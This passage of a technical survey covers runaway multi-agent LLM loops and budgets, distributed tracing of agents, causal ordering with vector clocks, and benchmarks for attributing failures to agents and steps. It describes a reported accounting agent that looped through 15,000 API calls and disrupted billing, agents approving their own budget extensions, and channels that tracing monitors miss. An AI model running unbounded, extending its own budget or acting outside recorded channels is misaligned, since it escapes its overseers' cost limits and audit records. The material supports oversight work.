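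If developers limit the number of calls, they don't have to predict what the models would do without a limit, because the code refuses further calls once the system reaches it. However, the limit also stops some runs that would have finished by themselves.

### Bounded recursion as a rule of the language

A programming language for agents can require a bound on every loop. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small language that does this, a typed lambda calculus in which every expression has a fixed type of input and output. It treats model requests and tools as black boxes. Developers write loops with a construct called fix, which takes a number n. On each pass, the agent receives a reference to itself that it can call to repeat the loop with n − 1. When n reaches zero, the loop returns its current value.

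Liu proves that such a loop ends after at most n passes, and verifies the core results with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. As with the shared budget, the result assumes that every model request and every tool returns. Liu acknowledges that real services may not return, because of timeouts and rate limits.

According to Liu, a limit of n passes also limits the total cost to n times the price of the most expensive request. For 20 passes at $0.01 per request, that is $0.20. However, a normal pass includes a model request and then a tool use, and Liu allows for two requests per pass in the tests. If both cost a cent, $0.40 is the safer figure. The conversation also grows with each pass, so the formula must use the price of the longest request, which is usually the last.

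The proof assumes that each pass calls the loop again at most once, which limits what it can guarantee for agents that call one another freely. If a planner splits its job between two copies of itself, and each copy does the same, n still limits the depth of the calls, but the total number of passes can exceed n. For n = 20, there can be 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 passes. The system still stops, but that many passes would probably be expensive. Liu represents a group chat as one bounded loop with a rule for choosing the next speaker, so the limit of n passes does apply to agents that take turns in that chat.

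Liu uses the language to derive 26 checks for the configuration files in which developers describe agents. One check catches a step limit of zero. Another catches a loop in which every option leads to another pass, usually because the agent has no tool for ending its work. A third catches group chats that have neither a limit on turns or rounds nor a message that ends the conversation. An agent that has no clean way to finish but does have a step limit gets a warning instead of an error.

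Liu ran the checks on 835 configurations from GitHub and found 94.1% of them "structurally incomplete". More than half came from CrewAI, a framework whose users define their tools in Python code, so the configuration file is incomplete by design. The 94.1% figure is therefore not the share of configurations that are faulty.

Liu found 88 configurations with no stopping mechanism. Another 95 had a step limit but no clean ending, so their agents would keep working until they reached the limit. A further 300 relied on the framework's own code to stop them.

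Even the 88 come from reading configuration files, which leave a lot out. Liu checked 50 reported errors of various types by hand and found that 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment setting supplied the missing part. When an automatic analysis also read the Python code, only one false alarm remained. Someone with only the configuration files therefore can't reliably tell whether a system has a bound.

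Liu's 88 configurations are about 10% of the sample, while Hou and colleagues confirmed loops in 0.7% of their projects. The two figures measure different things, because IAL-Scan reads the rest of the code and accepts a framework's default limit as a bound. They also come from different samples. Neither is a good estimate of how many deployed systems could run forever.

### Limits that frameworks already provide

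Frameworks usually include a way to stop a loop. The table below lists the methods Hou and colleagues name, and the last column gives the loops they confirmed in projects built with each framework.

| Framework | Built-in limit | Confirmed loops (projects) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | recursion limit | 23 (16) |
| AutoGen | termination conditions, including a maximum number of turns | 22 (15) |
| LangChain AgentExecutor | maximum number of iterations | 5 (3) |
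| CrewAI | maximum number of iterations | 4 (4) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | maximum number of turns, with an error when a run exceeds it | 4 (3) |

The counts show that having a limit available is not enough, because developers leave it out, switch it off, set it too high to be useful or attach it to the wrong part of the path. LangChain's documentation warns that removing its limit could lead to an infinite loop. The counts can't be used to rank the frameworks, since they don't show how many projects used each one.

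A default limit protects developers who never think about loops. One of IAL-Scan's six false alarms was a supervisor agent that looked unbounded but had a default limit of three iterations. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets where the loop arises and carry them along the whole path, so that a call to another agent doesn't reset the count. OpenAI's Responses API, by contrast, has no fixed limit on the depth or total number of subagents.

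Some developers rely on spending alerts instead, but an alert may come too late to cap spending. According to a practitioner cited by InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service acts on budgets only when it refreshes its budget data. A burst of spending can therefore continue for hours. Amazon's activity log shows a model request within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later.

### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

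An agent can do a lot of damage before such an alert arrives. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The cloud charges came to about $50,000, and the agent disrupted ongoing business transactions.

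This case involved a single agent. It is evidence of what a missing bound can cost, but not of how often groups of agents get into loops. A limit on calls between agents would not have helped, because the agent didn't need to call another agent to run up the bill.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds some details missing from the Help Net Security article. The agent was supposed to reconcile a financial company's ledger and could write directly to its billing databases. When it came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. The account is second-hand, and Churchill's company runs its own agents and sells related services. If the account is right, the loop has the same form as the retry loops that Hou and colleagues found most often.

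Liu puts a typical model request at one to three seconds, so an agent making one request after another could make at most 3,600 an hour. The accounting agent made more than four times as many, which suggests that it sent several requests at once or sent many of them to services faster than a language model. In either case, a limit on the agent's turns could have been much too loose, since one turn may produce many requests.

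At about $3.33 per request, a budget of 200 requests would have stopped the agent after it had spent roughly $670. Churchill argues for such a check before each paid action. It would have limited the bill more reliably than the harm to the company's transactions, because even one wrong entry in a billing database can cause trouble. Revoking the agent's write access to the databases would have prevented it from making such entries.

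### What a bound costs

The main objection to bounds is that they cut off useful work. A hard task may need more calls than anyone expected, and if the budget runs out just before the end, the user pays for nearly all of the work and gets nothing usable. A researcher agent that follows an unexpected lead may make as many calls as one that is repeating itself, so a call count alone may not distinguish them.

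This is a good argument against tight bounds, but a bound can be loose. Suppose a normal run needs 20 requests and one run in a hundred would loop forever. A budget of 200 requests allows ten times the normal number, and the loops add an average of only 2 requests per run, or 10%. With a budget of 1,000, they would add 10 requests per run, or 50%, which may still be acceptable if some legitimate tasks are very long. Without a budget, the average has no limit. The choice is harder if legitimate runs vary so much in length that even the largest acceptable budget would cut many of them off.

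Few studies have measured how often bounds interrupt good work. In Liu's tests, a research agent used 15 of the 40 requests its limit allowed, and two other agents used 8 of 20 and 3 of 10. These were Liu's own demonstrations, so they reveal little about difficult tasks. In the multi-agent traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled, failure to recognise completion was about twice as common as stopping too early, which suggests that those systems ran too long more often than they ended too soon.

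Developers can make a bound less disruptive without removing it. The code can reserve the last 10% of the budget solely for collecting what the agents have produced. It can also save the state of the run and prompt a person to extend the budget. The guarantee still holds if each extension needs a new decision by someone outside the system, but not if an agent can approve its own extensions, since it could then keep the run going indefinitely.

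The budget proof shows only that a run stops, not that it succeeds. If the writer and the checker are stuck in a livelock over the introduction, the budget ends their exchange with whichever version came last. Detecting the livelock earlier would save money, but it wouldn't repair the introduction.

Other agents may mistake an interrupted result for a finished one. In Liu's language, a loop whose bound reaches zero returns its current value, which has the same type as a proper answer, so the next agent can't tell from the type whether the work is complete. The code should therefore give each result a separate status showing whether the work finished or the bound cut it off.

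The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit. But if a developer's code catches the error and tries again with a new turn limit, and nothing limits the number of attempts, the system can still loop forever. A single budget shared by all attempts prevents this.

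## What must be recorded to reconstruct what happened?

After a run stops, its developers may need to work out which agents acted, what text each one had in its context, and which earlier events could have affected what it did. A chronological log is rarely enough, because messages from agents working at the same time are mixed together, and a line such as "draft received" doesn't show which draft it was or which agent sent it.

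Developers of large web services have the same problem, because one click can set off work on dozens of machines. They use distributed tracing, and its standards now cover agents too. Tracing works well when calls form a tree, but it needs additions when agents call one another freely.

### Spans and traces

A span is the record of one timed operation, such as an agent's turn, a request to a model or a web search. It has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans that stem from one request share a trace ID and together form a trace. A trace in this narrower sense might not include the text of any message.

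A short run of the four agents might produce these spans:

| Span | Parent | Seconds from start |
|---|---|---|
| planner: produce report | none | 0–60 |
| researcher: find costs | planner: produce report | 2–20 |
| web search | researcher: find costs | 5–8 |
| writer: draft report | planner: produce report | 21–50 |

Software can rebuild the tree from the parent column alone, even if the spans arrive out of order from different machines. If the search fails, a developer can follow the parents to find out on whose behalf it ran.

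Tracing software usually sends a span, the record of one operation, to storage only when the operation ends. In a deadlock, the waiting agents never finish, so their spans may be missing from the run that a developer wants to explain. Writing a separate record when each operation starts avoids this.

### When a step has several causes

A span has at most one parent. That suits a web request, which has one caller, but an agent's turn often has several causes. Suppose the writer waits for both the researcher's notes and the checker's comments on the outline before it drafts. Whichever span the developer chooses as the parent, the tree leaves out at least one cause. In the table above, the parent is the planner's span, so the tree doesn't connect the draft to the notes.

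The researcher may also reply after the planner's span has ended, and someone then has to decide whether the reply belongs to the old trace or a new one. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux could be recorded as one very long trace or as hundreds of short ones with nothing connecting them.

Many tracing systems therefore support span links, which point from one span to another that isn't its parent, in the same trace or a different one. The writer's span can keep the planner's span as its parent and link to the spans that produced the notes and the comments. In a long exchange, each message can start a new trace that links back to the message it answers. With links, the record becomes a graph without cycles, much like the execution graph in *DIG to Heal*.

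However, developers usually have to add the links themselves. Tracing software can often fill in the parent automatically because it keeps track of the operation in progress, but that doesn't show which messages prompted an agent's turn. A simple rule is to link each turn to every message the agent received since its previous turn.

### Carrying identifiers between agents and tools

An agent has to pass its span's identifier to the agent it calls, or the called agent's spans will start a separate trace. W3C's *Trace Context* defines standard HTTP headers for this. The main header, traceparent, contains the trace ID and the caller's span ID. The receiver copies the trace ID into its own spans and records the caller's span as the parent.

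Agents that run as separate services, perhaps at different companies, can communicate through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves tracing to established enterprise practices. A2A messages usually travel over HTTP, so they can carry the traceparent header. *Tracing Remote Agents* describes how the AG2 agent framework sends the header with every A2A call. Openlayer, a monitoring company, documents the same method for A2A's Python and JavaScript packages.

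The header can still get lost. In February 2026, a contributor to the agent platform kagent proposed a fix for a controller that dropped the header when forwarding calls to agents (syn-zhu, 2026, *propagate trace context end-to-end for agent Services*). Such a fault is easy to miss because the agents still receive their work and only the trace is broken.

The identifiers may also travel only from caller to server. Under a tracing extension for A2A published by Aion, a server should not return trace data in its response, and both sides are meant to compare their records in a shared store. If the other agent belongs to a company that doesn't share its records, the caller's developers see only a request, a delay and an answer.

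Many agents call tools through another protocol, MCP. Two programs on the same computer can exchange MCP messages through plain input and output streams, which have no headers, so the identifiers have to go inside the message. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project documented in its 28 July 2026 version that they go in a field called `_meta`, under the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds any other values to pass along.

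Several packages already did this, but both sides need to use the same field name. Cole, who proposed the same convention for a protocol between client programs and agents, gives the example of one side writing `_meta.traceparent` while the other looks for `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Both sides would then record their spans correctly, but nobody could join the two sets of spans.

MCP reserves these names but doesn't require anyone to use them. According to *Server Context*, Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Ruby package, the package only passes the values through unchanged, and the application must connect them to tracing software. But Strands Agents reports that version 2 of the Python package propagates the identifiers natively.

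In the July version, the maintainers also removed the session identifier, which a server could assign and every later request then had to repeat. It had given inspectors a crude way to group requests. The Model Context Protocol specification now makes explicit that clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection, so the connection doesn't identify the run either. A tool that needs to keep state between requests can return a handle, such as a basket number, for the model to pass back as an ordinary argument. This makes inspection easier because the handle appears in the recorded tool calls.

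If a connection breaks before a response is complete, the client must send the request again with a new request ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. By then the tool may already have made a payment or deleted a file. The record would show two requests with different IDs, and unless the client's software links them, an inspector can't easily tell whether the client retried the request or the agent decided to make it a second time.

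### What the tracing standards record by default

The identifiers link spans but don't specify what each span contains. Ordinary tracing has span types for web requests and databases but none for invoking an agent (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, is filling this gap. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool, and names their attributes. The project later added an operation for invoking a whole workflow and distinguished agents on remote services from those in the same process.

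These conventions still have "Development" status, so names can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Older tracing packages keep using older names unless a user switches them over, so two agents in one system may describe the same operation differently.

When one agent invokes another, the conventions require software to record only the operation and the model's provider in every case. Software should also record the agent's name, the model and the conversation's identifier if it has them. The agent's instructions and messages are "Opt-In", so software records them only if someone turns that on. A system can therefore follow the conventions fully without storing any of the text. Its developers could then see that the writer called the checker, waited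 12 seconds and used 4,000 tokens, but not what the writer asked.

### What could have influenced what

Parents and links record causes that somebody knew about when the software ran. A developer often also wants to rule causes out, for example by finding out whether the checker's warning could have affected the writer's draft. Clock times alone can't settle this, because the warning may have come before the draft without ever reaching the writer.

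Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't need clocks. The relation "happened before", written a → b, is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. Within a single process, every event happened before the ones that follow it.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt, even when sender and recipient are different processes.
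3. The relation carries along chains, so a → b and b → c together give a → c.

This report treats each agent as a process. In Lamport's words, a → b means that "it is possible for event a to causally affect event b". If neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent, even if one takes place an hour after the other.

Lamport also gave each process a counter. The process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that a → b.

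Vector clocks show whether one event happened before another. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, credits them to Mattern in 1989. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message. When it receives a message, it sets each counter in its list to the higher of the current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter. Event a happened before event b exactly when no number in a's list exceeds the matching number in b's list and at least one is lower.

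For example, agent A asks agents B and C for help, and both reply. Each list gives the counters of A, B and C, in that order.

| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| A sends a request to B | [1,0,0] |
| A sends a request to C | [2,0,0] |
| B receives its request | [1,1,0] |
| B replies | [1,2,0] |
| C receives its request | [2,0,1] |
| C replies | [2,0,2] |

B's reply has the list [1,2,0] and C's has [2,0,2]. B's first number is lower but its second is higher, so neither list comes before the other. The replies are therefore concurrent, and neither can have caused the other, even if the wall clock puts C's reply five seconds after B's. Lamport's single counters would give the replies the numbers 3 and 4, which look like an order but aren't evidence of one.

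The same comparison shows that A's request to C can't have affected B's reply, since [2,0,0] and [1,2,0] are also incomparable. The two replies may still share a mistake, because A could have misread the task before it wrote to either agent and passed the misreading to both.

Suppose A then receives B's reply at [3,2,0] and C's at [4,2,2]. Everything in the table could now have influenced A's next step, but the vector clock doesn't show what did. A may ignore B's reply and write a report based entirely on C's. In a long run, almost every event may causally precede the last few steps, so causal order rules out few possible causes.

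Recording the text that the model received rules out more possible causes. A model's output depends on the model, its settings, chance and its input. If A's software removed B's reply from the conversation before A wrote the report, the reply could have affected the report only indirectly, for example through something A wrote in between. Even if the reply was in the input, A might have written the same report without it.

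Lamport's definition applies to any system of processes that exchange messages, including agents that act concurrently and call one another freely. The lists of counters can also cover new agents if each agent treats a missing counter as zero. But the lists can get long. In a full OpenClaw tree of 3,905 subagents, a single message could carry thousands of counters. Instead, the software can store, with each event, the identifiers of the agent's previous event and of any message the agent received. A program can compute the causal order from these identifiers after the run.

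### What a usable record contains

For a developer to explain a step, the record needs more than the order of events. It should include at least the following:

| What to record | Why a developer needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input of each model request, including instructions | Software may shorten or rearrange a conversation before the model reads it, so the messages sent to an agent don't establish what its model received |
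| The full output | It contains the agent's decisions, including calls that the code then refused |
| Model version and settings | The same input can produce a different output with another model or temperature (a setting for how random the output is) |
| Tool requests and results | A web page or database may have changed by the time someone looks again |
| Permissions in force at each action | They separate an agent that got around a restriction from one that its developers had allowed to act |
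| The creation of each agent, with its creator and instructions | It shows where an agent that appears during the run came from, and what its task was |
| What happened to each message | A message that nobody delivered and one that the recipient discarded can lead to the same missing section |

The record should hold both the model name the developer requested and the name of the model that answered, because the two can differ. In the OpenTelemetry conventions' example, a request for "gpt-4" is answered by "gpt-4-0613". According to the conventions, the recorded provider may also not be the actual one, because several providers accept requests in OpenAI's format. Developers can also record the seed, a number that some services use to make random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

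Permissions must be recorded separately because the standard attributes for creating an agent don't include them. An agent's instructions are no substitute, since they may forbid the researcher agent to edit the budget while its password still lets it do so. Permissions can also change during a run, and a copy of the current settings won't show what an agent could do earlier. Kube Agentic Networking, a proposal for agents on the Kubernetes platform, would at least send, with the trace, the identifier of the user who delegated authority.

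### Storage and privacy

Full inputs take up a lot of space because each one repeats the conversation so far. In the earlier example, where the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per pass, the inputs for a hundred passes take up about 20 megabytes at four bytes per token. If the software instead stores each new piece of text once and keeps references to the pieces that made up each input, it needs about 0.4 megabytes plus the references. It must also record every summary and deletion, or nobody can rebuild the exact inputs.

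Operators of large services often save space by keeping only a sample of traces. If they keep 5% at random, they will probably lose the trace of any particular failure. If an exchange spans two linked traces and the software samples each one independently, it will keep both only 0.25% of the time. Operators can instead wait until each run ends and keep the traces of runs that failed, but that doesn't help with incidents that nobody notices at the time, like those in *When Errors Become Narratives*.

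A complete record also contains whatever the agents handled, such as customers' letters, medical details and passwords. That is a good reason for OpenTelemetry to make recording the text optional, even though the text explains most failures. Developers can remove sensitive values before storage, but sometimes a removed value is the cause of the failure. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a supervisor agent kept failing to log in because it didn't know the right username format. Blacking out every username in the record would have hidden that cause.

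As a compromise, developers can keep the text in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date, and put only references to it in the spans. They can also replace a sensitive value with a code computed from the value and a secret key. An inspector can then see that two agents used the same account number without learning the number. Baggage can travel to every service further along the chain, so a user's identifier placed there to help with tracing may end up with an outside company.

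### Messages that the tracer never sees

Agents can also influence one another through channels that tracing software doesn't cover. Lamport described a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call. No method based only on the recorded events can guarantee the right order.

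Agents may communicate through a shared file, a database, an email account or a web page. When a writer agent opens a table that a researcher agent saved, the trace contains two file operations with no link between them. The software can add the link if it records a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, at every read and write. It can then match the file the writer read to the one the researcher saved.

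Recording is harder when agents have a command line, because the researcher can run a script that opens fifty files while the tracer records only one command. Developers can instead record file access in the operating system, or put the agents in an isolated environment where all network traffic passes through recording software. Neither method records what happens within an outside service. If B posts on a website and C later reads a page that quotes the post, B's developers may have no way to find the connection. The connection is also missing from the record when a person copies text from one agent's chat into another's.

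A channel missing from the record can reverse a conclusion about causes. In the example with A, B and C, suppose B saves its results in a shared file just after replying, and C reads the file before it replies. If the software treats saving and reading a file like sending and receiving a message, B saves at [1,3,0], C reads at [2,3,2], and C replies at [2,3,3]. B's reply at [1,2,0] now happened before C's. If the software misses the file, the replies still look concurrent, and a developer would wrongly conclude that B had no influence on C.

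Clock times are a useful fallback. If the clocks are accurate enough and C replied before B saved the file, the file can't have influenced that reply, even if the tracer missed other channels. If C replied afterwards, the file may have influenced the reply, and the developer has to look for evidence that C read it.

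## Can the agent and the step that caused a failure be found from the record?

Current methods find the agent that caused a failure more often than the exact step. In tests on failed runs that experts labelled by hand, the best methods published by October 2026 identify the responsible agent in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases and the right step in about a third to a half. In all of these tests, only one agent acted at a time.

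Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step that caused a failure. An ordinary program often reports an error at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently, and the cause may be an early decision whose effects appear only many steps later. A developer who starts from a wrong final answer may therefore have to read the whole trace.

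### The decisive error

Suppose the four agents produce a report in five steps:

1. The planner asks the researcher for last year's costs.
2. The researcher reads the wrong row of a table and sends the writer the figure for the year before.
3. The writer drafts the report with that figure.
4. The checker, whose instructions tell it to compare every figure with its source, approves the draft.
5. The planner delivers the report.

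Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run, let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly there, with all earlier steps unchanged. The decisive step is then

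i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

In the example, correcting step 2 would have prevented the failure. Correcting step 4 would have too, because the checker would have sent the draft back. Step 2 is earlier, so the researcher is responsible under the definition.

An annotator has to decide which steps are mistakes before applying the formula. If the planner had written the right figure into its request at step 1, the report would also have been correct, but few people would call the planner's ordinary request an error.

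### The first benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or roughly 27 minutes per run. CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the runs, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced the other 58. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaptainAgent runs average 8.7 steps and the Magentic-One runs 51.6.

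Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step. In the second, it reads one step at a time from the beginning and stops at the first step it classifies as decisive. In the third, a binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

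Reading everything at once was the most accurate way to name the agent (53.5%), and reading step by step was the most accurate way to name the step, though it was right only 14.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs an overview of several agents' behavior to decide which one is responsible, but struggles to find one detail in a long text. The binary search needs only six answers for a run of 64 steps, but it can't recover from a wrong answer. If each answer were right 75% of the time, all six would be right only 18% of the time.

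All three methods beat random guessing in the original study. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) later compares them in the harder setting, where the model doesn't know the correct answer to the task. A random guess finds the right step in 19.1% of the CaptainAgent runs, while the three methods find it in 16% to 18%. In short runs, simply asking a model for the decisive step may therefore be no better than guessing.

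### How much the inputs help

The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. In the example, such a log would show that the researcher sent the wrong year's figure, but not whether it misread the table or its software gave it an old table. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

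A second benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs. A program placed between the agents and the language model recorded every request and reply without changing the agents. The record of each run also includes the agents' instructions and tools, the system's code, and a working copy of the system. Captain-Agent supplied 85 of the failures and Magentic-One 91. The other 44, a fifth of the total, came from SWE-Agent, which is a single coding agent rather than a group. The benchmark treats its planning and tool-use parts as separate components.

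The best method that only reads the trace uses an agent that can skim every step's output and then open the full input of any suspicious step. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the record missing. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' setup and the system's design.

| What the method could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
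| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

With the full trace, the method's accuracy is 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step. Without inputs and metadata, it loses nearly half of its accuracy on steps but less than a fifth on agents. This is good evidence for recording the full input of every model request, at least if developers want to find the exact step. Accuracy also depends on knowing the right answer to the task. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

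The scores for identifying the responsible agent are less impressive than they look, because agents that browse the web, edit code or do other practical work caused roughly half of the failures. A method that always picked such an agent would often be right without using the trace.

In Magentic-One runs, the method was also better at finding late mistakes than early ones. It found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third, and most of Magentic-One's decisive errors come early. Chen and colleagues explain that a bad plan may look reasonable until something that depends on it fails.

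Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy to 66.7% for the agent and 33.3% for the step. It identified the correct step in about seven more of the 220 failures than it did without rerunning. The method picks up to three suspected steps, changes the input at each one to avoid the suspected mistake, and examines the next three steps. It does not check whether the whole task then succeeds, so it tests less than the definition of a decisive error requires. Chen and colleagues chose the short window partly because many failures come from the design of the whole system, and correcting one step may not save those runs.

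### Following an error through the run

Newer methods do better on Who&When by working out how information moved between steps before identifying the agent and step that caused the failure. One of them, EMFA, published by Liao and colleagues in October 2026, has five stages, which would go roughly as follows in the report example.

First, a model derives the requirements from the task, such as "costs for last year". It then searches backwards through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the task, and finds the delivered report at step 5. The failure becomes visible at this step but may have begun earlier.

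Second, the model turns the log into a graph by drawing an arrow from each step that produced a piece of information to each step that used it. An arrow runs from step 2 to step 3 because step 3 used the researcher's figure, and another runs from step 3 to step 4 because step 4 used the draft.

Third, EMFA follows the arrows backwards from the wrong report and drops every step that didn't contribute to it. It then goes forwards through the remaining steps and labels what each one did to the information. Here, step 2 introduced the wrong figure and step 3 passed it on. If the researcher had also misspelled a company's name and the writer had fixed it, EMFA would mark that error as corrected and stop treating it as a likely cause. Separately, a model looks for loops in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress, since these loops may not follow any flow of information.

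Fourth, EMFA picks at most two suspects from the flow of information and two from the loops. It gives priority to the earliest uncorrected error, which here is step 2.

Finally, a model judges whether a small repair to each suspected step would have prevented the failure. EMFA doesn't run the system again, so this judgment is an informed guess.

The table shows the Who&When results that Liao and colleagues report when the methods aren't given the correct answer. Some of the other methods' scores come from their original papers. CHIEF, the best earlier method for finding the step that caused a failure, also builds a graph of causes.

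| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| One step at a time | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

The improvement over simple prompting is large, but EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small. In the Magentic-One runs, EMFA identifies two more correct steps out of 58 than CHIEF does. In 41% of those runs, EMFA identifies the right agent but the wrong step, so a developer may check the right instructions but the wrong part of the conversation.

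Without its search for loops, the method's accuracy at finding the step that caused a failure fell from 50.0% to 33.3% in the CaptainAgent runs. In the Magentic-One runs, it fell by less than two points.

Some of EMFA's success may come from matching how the benchmark's annotators assign blame. The method has fixed rules for dividing blame between, for instance, the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. Such rules can raise the score even if they don't improve the analysis of causes. EMFA also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its developers wrote the prompts with GPT-4o in mind.

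DCFA, from September 2026, also builds a graph and then estimates how the outcome would change if certain steps were different. It is given the correct answer to the task, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Averaged over six language models, it found the right step in 44.8% of the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs. The best competing method in the same test, ECHO, scored 32.3% and 16.7%. DCFA takes about five minutes per run, compared with 15 seconds for reading the whole log at once.

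In these tests, the procedure mattered more than the strength of the model. GPT-5 found 15.9% of the decisive steps in the CaptainAgent runs when it read the whole log, and 47.6% with DCFA. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, found 31.0% by reading the whole log, about twice GPT-5's share. None of the studies of EMFA, DCFA or ASCon (a trained model described next) included the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

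The highest scores come from a different benchmark, TracerTraj. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 3,208 failed runs from TracerTraj. On 790 other runs from it, the model identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. StepFinder, the best earlier method on this benchmark, scored 75.2% and 52.7%.

TracerTraj's labels were generated automatically, partly by planting faults in runs, and planted faults may be easier to recognize than natural ones. When Jiang and colleagues applied ASCon to Who&When without further training, its accuracy dropped to 45.7% for identifying the agent and 20.1% for identifying the step. A developer whose system differs from the training examples should probably expect a similar drop.

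ASCon was still useful as a source of hints. On Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3% of the decisive steps alone and 43.5% when it also received ASCon's estimates.

### Two definitions, two culprits

The two hand-labelled benchmarks can attribute the same failure to different agents. TraceElephant labels the first step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. If an agent makes a mistake but a later agent has the explicit job of catching it, the run could still be saved, so the label goes to the step where the later agent misses the mistake.

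In the report example, the researcher's mistake at step 2 didn't make failure certain, because the checker had instructions to compare every figure with its source. The correct answer in TraceElephant would therefore be the checker at step 4, while in Who&When it would be the researcher at step 2. A method that chose step 2 on both benchmarks would be marked right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant for the same account of events.

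The answer also depends on the checker's instructions. If they covered only spelling, no agent would have had the job of catching the wrong figure, and TraceElephant's rule would attribute the failure to the researcher, even though the researcher's behavior would be the same in both cases. This is another reason for a trace to include instructions.

Blaming step 2 suggests a better way of reading tables, while blaming step 4 suggests a better check, which might also catch the writer's errors. A developer might reasonably make both repairs. Neither diagnosis settles who is legally or organizationally responsible, since software can't bear that responsibility.

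TraceElephant's definition is also hard to apply literally. The planner might happen to look up the costs again at step 5 and correct the report, so strictly speaking, failure isn't inevitable until the planner delivers the report. Annotators have to judge which corrections are reasonable to expect, and a chance second lookup presumably isn't.

Even when a failure is correctly attributed, a developer usually still has to fix the system. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, that existing systems largely can't turn a diagnosis into changes such as new roles or a different pattern of communication.

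### When several mistakes would each be enough

Some failures have no decisive error under the first definition. Suppose the researcher sends the wrong costs and the writer leaves out a section on risks that the user had asked for. Either mistake alone makes the report unacceptable, so correcting only one of them doesn't turn the failure into a success. The set in the formula is therefore empty and has no smallest member.

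For such cases, Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. To estimate this, DCFA has a model write a corrected version of the run. DCFA then replaces the first i steps with their corrected versions and leaves the later ones unchanged. A model predicts the final answer, and DCFA measures how similar that answer is to the correct one. If S(i) is the similarity after i corrections, step i gets a score of S(i) − S(i − 1).

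The order of the corrections affects who gets the blame. If S could only be 0 for an unacceptable report and 1 for an acceptable one, correcting the researcher's step first would leave S at 0, because the section would still be missing. Correcting the writer's step next would raise S to 1, so the writer would get all the blame. If the steps were corrected in the opposite order, the researcher would get it all.

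DCFA's graded similarity makes the result less extreme, because each correction can bring the answer a little closer to the correct one. But similarity is a rough measure of success, since a report with one wrong digit in the total may be almost identical to the correct report and still be useless.

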